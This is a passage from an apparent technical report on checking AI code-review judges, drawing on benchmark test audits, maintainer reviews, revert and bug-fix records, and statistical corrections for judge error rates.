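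In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another tool finds the nearby lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

In the second stage, GPT-5 writes variants of the official fix that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the official fix. If a faulty variant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it. The improved tests therefore depend partly on the judgment of language models.

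Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.78%), across 251 of the 500 tasks. The first stage alone would have exposed failures in 198 tasks. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it fifth. The cost was about $5 for each task in which the tests exposed a failure, or roughly $1,250 in total.

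These counts give a rough estimate of the original tests' wrong-acceptance rate. Of 15,000 attempts (30 agents on 500 tasks), 3,959 failed the original tests and another 2,184 failed only the new ones. If all 6,143 of these patches were wrong, the original tests accepted 36% of the wrong patches. For the five highest-ranked agents, the figure ranges from 35% to 44%. A project's own tests may therefore miss nearly as large a share of wrong patches as some AI judges do, although the judges in the Django experiment saw only patches that had already passed such tests.

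The new tests also spread out the top five agents' scores slightly, from a range of 2.4 percentage points to 4.2. A score of 63% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points, so the agents' new order is still uncertain.

One of the Django tasks shows how tests can miss a fault, and why people might disagree about whether it is one. The issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail if the password is stored as a number, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. This is the same kind of dispute as the one over the labels in the Claude 5.5 experiment.

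Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests demanded behaviour specific to the official fix. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. When Yu and colleagues left out the 53 tasks, rejections fell to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks accounted for 23% of the rejections even after the repairs. Some of the repaired tests may still be too strict, or those tasks may be easy to get wrong.

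The method also needs an official fix, which a new pull request doesn't have. A team can use it to measure a judge on old issues, but not to check new changes before merge.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, looked for the opposite error. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in at least 59.4% of them:

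- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
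- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and overly strict tests are one cause of failure, so such tests are probably more common in the audit than in the rest of the benchmark. If every task outside the audit were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be flawed. A model that couldn't guess the unstated requirements would then struggle to score above 84%.

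When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Some further gains may come from memorization more than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't in the issue, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

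OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

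Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements, which could make a good patch fail. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

Passing a broken task must be fairly common. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It may have done so with incomplete patches, lucky guesses or remembered fixes.

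A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

If tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, the two errors can cancel out in a model's score but still shrink the differences between models. Suppose a model gets 70% of tasks right, and the tests accept 36% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones. Its score would be 73.8%, close to the true 70%. But Youden's *J* would be only 0.54 (0.90 − 0.36), so any real difference between two models would shrink by nearly half in their scores.

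### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch that passes good tests, for example because the patch is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers from three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The patches used in the main comparison had all passed the benchmark's tests.

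The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised a fix their project had already merged. They reviewed the patches without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

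METR included 47 of the original human-written fixes to measure how much maintainers' decisions vary. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had merged every one. METR therefore divided each model's score by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of issues got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

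The adjustment is uncertain because 47 fixes are too few to measure the acceptance rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap remains, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error suggests, because that figure leaves out the uncertainty in the acceptance rate.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem, some because they broke other code, and some because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches didn't fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus had many fewer outright test failures and more patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. GPT-5's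 code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

A maintainer's rejection therefore doesn't always mean that the patch is wrong. If a team has told its judge to ignore style, it should leave out rejections based on code quality when it calculates *m*. Even then, the labels will contain errors. The maintainers turned down 32% of fixes that their own projects had merged, although they rated about 85% of the fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how polished a patch needs to be.

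METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weaker evidence than the gap itself. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

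The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, which a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write mergeable patches. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

METR's results on overly strict tests look very different from OpenAI's, but the two are compatible. OpenAI found that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). With 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random.

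Real merge decisions are much easier to collect because GitHub already records them, but they are harder to interpret. Among the 33,596 AI-written pull requests studied in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 84% of those that changed documentation and 55% of those meant to improve performance. A product can therefore have a high merge rate because people give it easier work. A rejection also doesn't always mean the change was faulty. Peralta and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), found that only 35.7% of rejected AI-written pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Others may fail to merge because someone else has already fixed the issue.

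### Reverts and later fixes

After a merge, the code's history may show that something was wrong, and the clearest sign is a revert. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts among later changes to the file each pull request had altered most.

Developers may also leave the change in place and fix the fault. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took 4,505 merged AI-written pull requests and searched for bug fixes that edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. They found a candidate for 22.9% of the pull requests, but when they checked whether the candidates repaired the earlier change, they confirmed a fix for only 4.5%. A team that counted every later bug fix in the same file would therefore greatly overestimate its error rate.

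Two people labelled a first sample, and Claude Opus 4.8 then did most of that checking. One of the two later checked a further sample and found that 90% of the fixes the model had confirmed were genuine. So even this record of outcomes depends on an AI judge, although its task was easier because it could see both the original change and the proposed fix.

The table combines the merge rates from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* with these results. All three studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests from GitHub, but they select projects differently.

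| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged ones reverted within 90 days | Merged ones with a confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% (2 of 63) |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | not comparable |

Which product looks better depends on whether a team measures failure by reverts or by later fixes. Codex had the lowest revert rate and the highest rate of confirmed fixes, while Devin had the highest revert rate and one of the lower fix rates. Developers who use Codex may prefer to repair a faulty change rather than undo it, or people may give the products different kinds of work.

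Kraishan's revert rates may also be too high. The study identifies reverts by their messages, and a message can refer to a different change to the same file. The study also misses cases where a developer rewrites faulty code instead of reverting it.

Using the same observation period for agents and people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found confirmed fixes after 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. The data end in July 2025, so they cover products about a year older than today's.

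### Faults that never lead to a revert

A lower revert rate can coincide with more build failures. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, a study by Google researchers Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), followed 3.52 million changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. Its most detailed comparisons cover C++ code. AI-written changes were reverted about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, but they failed to build about 1.3 times as often.

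The AI-written code also used more resources after release. Over the year, computing use grew to 1.31 times its starting level for functions that were mostly AI-written and 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 and 1.25 times, respectively. The gaps are about 5% for computing and 8% for memory. A function that wastes some memory still returns the right answer, so nobody has an urgent reason to revert it.

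AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many comments that had to be resolved before merge as human-written changes did, so reviewers may have removed faults that would otherwise have led to reverts. The low revert rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the AI's original code was more reliable. The models may also have worked on different tasks than the people did, and some of the code came from older models.

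Another possible measure is how long code lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. With each pull request given equal weight, AI-written lines were about 17% less likely than human-written ones to be modified at any given time (hazard ratio 0.83). But the result depended on the agent, the merge date and the comparison method.

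How long code survives is also only loosely related to whether it is correct. A file's size and recent activity predicted later modification better than the code itself did. Faulty code can last for years in a file that nobody opens, while good code in a busy file may change within a week to add a new feature.

### Linking an outcome to its cause

To use any of these records, a team has to know which change caused the problem and who wrote it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) explains that this is difficult in ordinary projects because developers mix AI-written code with their own and often don't say they used AI. Tran and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the company's tools recorded the source of each piece of code as developers wrote it, but most teams have no such record. Even a label can mislead, and He and colleagues warn that the "created by AI" label may have gone to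 safer changes at the company where merged pull requests per engineer doubled.

The method of tracing a fault can also favour one group. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had made the previous change to the same file before each bug fix written by a person. Claude Code had made that change only 0.33 times as often as its share of all changes would predict. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents.

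The method leaves out fixes written by AI, which may explain why AI-written code seems to need fewer fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent wrote 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, and people wrote 27.4%. If the projects in the other study are similar in this respect, counting only human fixes would miss most repairs to AI-written code. The previous change to a file may also be unrelated to the bug.

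### Delay and rarity

Among the confirmed fixes that arrived within 30 days, about half came in the first week. A team could therefore get an early warning within days but would have to wait at least a month for a fuller count, and some faults take much longer to appear. By then the team may have changed its coding model or judge, so the count would describe a setup it no longer uses.

The number of changes needed depends on how common the outcome is. If the share of merged changes that need a confirmed fix doubled from 4.5% to 9%, a team would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with about 480 merged changes from each period, a number many teams could reach.

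Incidents, such as outages that affect users, are much rarer. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a very large, unnamed company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day and only a small fraction cause severe incidents. The study uses only outages that the company could trace to a particular change, so it leaves out failures with several causes or no identifiable cause.

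Suppose one change in 10,000 causes an outage, and the rate then doubles. Detecting the increase with the same 80% chance would take about 235,000 changes from each period. A company that merges 20,000 changes a day would merge that many in 12 days. A team that merges 10,000 a year would need more than 23 years for each period, so it can learn from individual outages but can't use their frequency to monitor its judge.

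This problem gets worse as code improves, because there are fewer failures to count, so each comparison takes longer. However, outcomes after merge don't crowd together at the top of a scale as a judge's scores do.

### What happens to the rejected changes?

Production records cover only the changes that reach production, so the team never finds out whether a rejected change would have worked or caused an outage. Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. If doctors operate only on patients with a suspicious scan, they don't learn how many tumours the scan missed in everyone else. With a merge gate, the flagged cases are the ones that go unchecked, so the team can't tell false alarms from correct rejections.

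The invented judge shows how much this matters. Out of 10,000 changes, it accepts 9,275 and rejects 725. Suppose that production eventually exposes every wrong change it accepted, so the team learns that there were 250. That still doesn't give the team the judge's wrong-acceptance rate:

| If the rejected changes were | Wrong changes in total | Wrong-acceptance rate *m* | False-alarm rate *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
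| all wrong | 975 | 26% | 0% |
| 250 wrong and 475 correct (the true case) | 500 | 50% | 5% |
| all correct | 250 | 100% | 7.4% |

More production data would make the count of 250 more certain but wouldn't help the team choose between the rows. Somebody has to examine a random sample of the rejected changes to do that.

Giving a reviewer only low-risk changes can also make it look much better than it is. Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews and merges changes that another model rates as low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

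These figures suggest that Meta is good at picking out safe changes, which frees people to review the riskier ones. They don't show how well RADAR's review detects faults. If the risk model works, the changes it selects would cause few incidents even if the review caught nothing. To measure the review separately, Meta would have to compare changes with similar risk scores that did and didn't go through the review, ideally assigned at random.

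### How the sources compare

The table compares the sources a team can use to check its judge. Tests and maintainers can assess both rejected and accepted changes, but post-merge records cover only accepted ones.

| Source | Delay | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own tests | Usually minutes to hours | Low once written | Any change, but only the behaviour that the tests check | Accept incomplete patches and reject valid alternatives |
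| Tests strengthened from an official fix | Available only after an official fix exists | About $5 per task in which they expose a failure, plus checking by hand | Past issues | Treat details of the official fix as requirements |
| Blind review by maintainers | Days or weeks | Hours of skilled work | Small samples, including rejected changes | Disagree about polish and mix code quality with correctness |
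| Ordinary merge decisions | Often minutes to hours | None beyond normal work | All submitted pull requests | Reflect the type of task and how closely anyone looked |
| Reverts | Days to months | Low | Merged changes | Miss quiet repairs and lasting inefficiency |
| Later bug fixes | Days to months | Moderate, because each link needs checking | Merged changes | Link unrelated changes and miss slow or unlabelled fixes |
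| Production incidents | Unpredictable | High, because each needs investigation | Released changes, with very few failures | Too rare for small teams and hard to trace to one change |
| Code survival | Months to years | Low | Merged lines | Reflects how busy a file is more than whether its code is correct |

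## How can a judge be checked and made to discriminate again?

A team can learn how good some of its past changes were from tests, maintainers and production records. By running the judge on those changes and counting its mistakes, the team can measure the wrong-acceptance rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Repairing a judge that does badly is harder. The published repairs recover only part of the lost discrimination, and some common remedies spread the scores out without making them more accurate.

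### Building an audit set

An audit set is a collection of changes whose correct verdicts the team already knows. It needs wrong changes to measure *m* and correct ones to measure *f*. The wrong ones can be real failures, such as merged changes that developers later reverted or repaired, or good changes with deliberately planted defects. All of them should pass the project's ordinary tests, because the changes the judge receives do too.

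A team can detect a decline much sooner with an audit set than from the pass rate. At the error rates from the Django experiment, a team with 5% wrong changes would need thousands of changes to detect from its pass rate that Opus had gone from high to low effort. With an audit set, it would need about 76 wrong changes at each setting.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such an audit for AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free control changes. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, so a team that counted only caught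 defects would have chosen one of them.

It also helps to record why the judge rejected each change. In Mahmud's Verilog study, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41% of them. The twelve judges together identified the actual defect in 94% of their correct rejections, so recording the reasons matters most for judges that reject a lot of code.

The labels used to test a judge also need checking. Most of Mahmud's judges at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by one specially trained model, but all of those apparent misses came from three modules that were labelled buggy even though their logic was sound. On the remaining modules, nine of the twelve judges missed none of that model's bugs. Controls can be mislabelled too. In the astrophysics audit, most of the objections to controls were about real weaknesses in the code or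 its tests.

The team should keep the audit set out of any training data and secret from anyone who tunes the judge's prompt. The repository-grading prompt described earlier did far worse on the full set than on the examples used to tune it. The set also needs fresh faults from the current coding model, because old faults may be easier to spot. The team can keep part of the set fixed to check whether the judge has changed, and renew the rest to see how it handles current faults.

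### Why planted defects can be too easy

Planted defects are easy to produce and the team knows what each one is, but judges may catch them more easily than real bugs. Mahmud's judges missed real bugs about three times as often as planted ones in the same designs. They rejected the correct versions at nearly the same rate in both tests (22% and 21%), so the difference came from the bugs. A planted bug often changes one visible operator, whereas a real bug is in code that a model wrote to look right.

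The gap appears much larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which compared five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. F1 combines the share of reported problems that are correct with the share of actual problems that the model reports, and a perfect score is 1.

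Much of that gap probably has other causes. The typical planted example was five lines long, while the typical real pull request was 117. A program labelled the real bugs from the lines that each fix had changed, some of which may have had nothing wrong with them. Mahmud's comparison is smaller but fairer, because it holds the design constant.

Planted defects would be better if they resembled honest mistakes. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which puts bugs into machine-learning code, rates their realism from 1 to 5. Obvious sabotage with made-up comments to justify it gets a 1. A 5 goes to bugs such as returning the positions of sorted items where the program needs their ranks, a mistake that runs without an error and looks plausible.

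Real failures are a biased sample in another way, since the team can only include the ones somebody noticed. *CR-Bench-v2*, which recommends testing review agents on known defects before deployment, has a similar limitation. Claude Opus 4.5 decided which of its real defects a reviewer could be expected to detect, and may have left out some that a person would have found. If an audit set includes both kinds of fault and the team scores them separately, it can at least see how much the results depend on the kind of fault.

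### Recovering the wrong share from the pass rate

Once a team knows both error rates, it can estimate how many of its changes are wrong. Solving the earlier equation for the acceptance rate, *A* = (1 − *f*) − *wJ*, for the wrong share *w* gives

*w* = (1 − *f* − *A*) / *J*

If every change were correct, the judge would accept a fraction 1 − *f* of them. The numerator is the actual acceptance rate's shortfall from that level. Each percentage point of wrong changes lowers the acceptance rate by *J* points, so dividing the shortfall by *J* gives the share of changes that are wrong. For the invented judge, with *f* at 5%, *J* at 0.45 and an acceptance rate of 86%, that share is (0.95 − 0.86)/0.45, or 20%.

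Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to AI judges. The correction depends on a realistic audit set. If planted defects make *m* look like 30% when it is really 50%, the team will calculate *J* as 0.65 and estimate that 14% of its changes are wrong, when the correct estimate is 20%.

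The correction breaks down as *J* approaches zero. A judge with a *J* of 0 accepts the same share of changes whatever *w* is, so the numerator and the denominator are both zero. Just above that point, the formula divides a small, noisy number by another small number. If the team knows *m* and *f* exactly and has *n* verdicts, the standard error of the estimate is

√[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*] / *J*

In practice, the team also has to estimate the error rates from *n*_w wrong changes and *n*_c correct ones. The standard error then becomes approximately

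√[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*_c + *w*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*_w] / *J*

The table gives the results for 1,000 verdicts when 20% of changes are wrong and *f* is 5%.

| How the team knows the error rates | Standard error, *J* = 0.45 | Standard error, *J* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 2.4 points | 15 points |
| From 100 wrong and 100 correct changes | 5.1 points | 40 points |

With a *J* of 0.05, the 95% interval would run from below zero to about 49% even if the team knew the error rates exactly, so they would learn almost nothing from it.

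When most changes are correct, the estimate depends far more on *f* than on *m*. If 5% of changes are wrong, a one-point error in *f* shifts the estimate 19 times as far as a one-point error in *m*. If the team used 5% for *f* when it was really 3%, they would estimate from the invented judge's pass rate that only 0.8% of changes are wrong. If *f* were really 2% and they still used 5%, the estimate would be negative. An audit set therefore needs plenty of correct changes as well as wrong ones. Lee and colleagues propose a way to divide the labelling between correct and wrong changes that narrows the final interval.

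Impossible estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Reusing error rates for another model

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it judges, so a team that compares two coding models can go badly wrong by measuring those rates once and using them for both. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but one judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

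That judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with an uncertainty range that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the range then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. These results are for multiple-choice answers, but a judge of code could have the same problem if one model's faults are harder to spot.

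Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from a random sample of human-labelled outputs by the model under test. Applied to code changes, its estimate of the wrong share is

wrong share in the sample + λ × (judge's rejection rate on the other changes − its rejection rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. When 20% of changes are wrong, it is about 0.6 for a judge with a *J* of 0.45 and 0.14 for one with a *J* of 0.05. As *J* falls to zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels, without amplifying the noise. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

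### Error rates known only within bounds

A small audit may show only that *m* is between 40% and 60% and *f* between 3% and 6%. With the invented judge's acceptance rate of 92.75%, the share of wrong changes could then be from 2.3% to 11.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to use such bounds along with the other evidence.

Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, uses a small random sample that people have labelled and a much larger set that has only the judge's verdicts. Each labelled change has one of four outcomes:

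- Wrong and accepted, with probability *wm*.
- Wrong and rejected, with probability *w*(1 − *m*).
- Correct and accepted, with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*).
- Correct and rejected, with probability (1 − *w*)*f*.

Each of the other changes is accepted with probability *A* and rejected with probability 1 − *A*. A program searches for the values of *w*, *m* and *f* that make all the observed counts most likely, keeping *m* and *f* within the bounds. The labelled sample has to be random, because a hand-built audit set that is half wrong would make *w* look like 50%.

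Shen, Balashankar and colleagues calculate the bounds from the labelled sample. They start by treating every error rate as equally likely, update on the labels, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge accepted 10 of 20 wrong changes, the bounds on *m* would be about 38% and 62%. If it accepted 100 of 200, they would narrow to about 46% and 54%.

Bounds reduce the noise in the estimate at the risk of some bias. If they exclude the true error rate, collecting more judge verdicts won't remove the bias. Very wide bounds make little difference. On toxic comments and unsafe chat answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't use bounds, which makes a typical error only about 5% smaller. Making separate estimates for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the squared error by up to about 30%. The gains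 were largest when there were few human labels. The experiments didn't include code.

No such method can gain much from a judge that barely discriminates. The same analysis gives the largest share of human labels that a judge can save when a team has to estimate the judge's error rates from the labels without bounds. With a *J* of 0.45 and a wrong share of 20%, unlimited verdicts reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by 27%. At a wrong share of 5%, the reduction is 14%. With a *J* of 0.05 and a wrong share of 20%, it is less than 1%.

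### Repairs that only spread the scores

All of these corrections estimate an average. A team can use them to estimate that 5% of its changes are wrong, but not to identify which ones, so they don't improve the gate. To improve the gate, a repair has to make the verdict depend on some property of the change that didn't affect it before.

Rescaling the scores or grading on a curve doesn't help a judge tell good changes from bad ones. If a judge that can't tell them apart is told to reject the worst tenth, it will reject about a tenth of the good changes and a tenth of the bad ones, and *J* will still be 0. Comparing changes directly can recover differences that a coarse scale hid, and an itemised list can make the judge check particular facts. The evidence that either has worked is a lower *m* on the audit set without an equal rise in *f*, not a wider spread of scores.

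Repeating the same review adds little. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three judges and took the majority verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules, so accuracy stayed the same or fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Raising the reviewer's effort did help in the Django experiment, probably because the model examined the code more thoroughly.

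### A panel with a veto

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore, reports the fullest test of judge panels on a programming task. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and then all fourteen judged all of the feedback. The judges were given the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results. They were judging comments about code, which is a different task from judging patches.

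People labelled nearly 6,000 feedback comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most of the invalid comments gave incorrect advice, and the rest referred to code the student hadn't written. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. In the terms used for patches, *f* was below 4% and *m* above 75%, so *J* was around 0.2 or lower. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the group's own summary, calls this rubber-stamping.

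Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its *J* of 0.37 was well above that of a typical judge in the study, although Jain and colleagues present its rejection of valid comments as a weakness. Whether it would make a better gate depends on how much harm false alarms do. In a set of 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 40 of the invalid comments and 150 of the valid ones.

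A majority vote of the fourteen judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges object. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, for a *J* of 0.26. That gain is small for fourteen reviews per comment. All fourteen judges missed the same 26% or more of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could have caught those.

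The veto looks much better for estimating the share of valid comments. Its largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge and 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers repaired missing verdicts. But it is accurate largely because its mistakes cancel out. In 1,000 comments, the veto would accept about 52 invalid ones and reject about 42 valid ones, so its estimate would be only one point too high despite 94 wrong verdicts. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

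### Correcting fourteen judges at once

The group's other repair extends the pass-rate correction to many judges. If model *i* writes valid comments a fraction *g*ᵢ of the time, judge *j* should accept this share of its comments:

*P*ᵢⱼ = *g*ᵢ(1 − *f*ⱼ) + (1 − *g*ᵢ)*m*ⱼ

Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns, one for each model and two for each judge. A program looks for the values of the unknowns that best fit the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from values people have measured. The penalty is heaviest for the judges' ability to catch invalid comments, where they make most of their mistakes.

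Without any human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the panel's. Acceptance rates alone can't determine the models' shares of invalid comments, because doubling every share and halving every judge's *J* would leave all 196 rates unchanged. With labels for one model's comments, the method matched the best panel. With labels for five of the six models, the largest error in estimating the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

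Labelling those comments took people about 200 hours for the five models that the group added to an earlier set of labels. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which was not true in Fiedler's biology test. It worked here on models from 2023 to 2025 and one kind of task, so a team would need to label some of a new coding model's work to know whether the assumption still held. Like the simpler correction, the method gives a more accurate average but doesn't catch any more of the invalid comments.

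### Rubrics that people have corrected

Telling the judge what a correct patch must do gives it more information. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google on bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as memory errors while a program runs. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug report and the official fix to draft a rubric stating the cause of the bug and the requirements for a valid fix. One developer edited the draft and another checked the edits. Gemini then judged patches against the final rubric.

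Human raters also agreed more when they shared rubrics. When three raters each wrote their own requirements and assessed 52 patches, their agreement was only 0.31, measured by a multi-rater kappa. Three new raters who shared rubrics reached 0.66.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting text. In 31 rubrics they removed unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In ten they loosened requirements that only the official fix would have met, and in nine they corrected factual errors. Half of the drafts needed edits equal to at least 14% of their length.

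Shi and colleagues then compared the judge with the consensus of three raters on 115 patches, all of which passed the test that had exposed the bug. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge received | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fix, no rubric | 29 (41%) | 7 (16%) | 0.43 |
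| Draft rubric | 19 (27%) | 15 (34%) | 0.39 |
| Corrected rubric | 22 (31%) | 3 (7%) | 0.62 |

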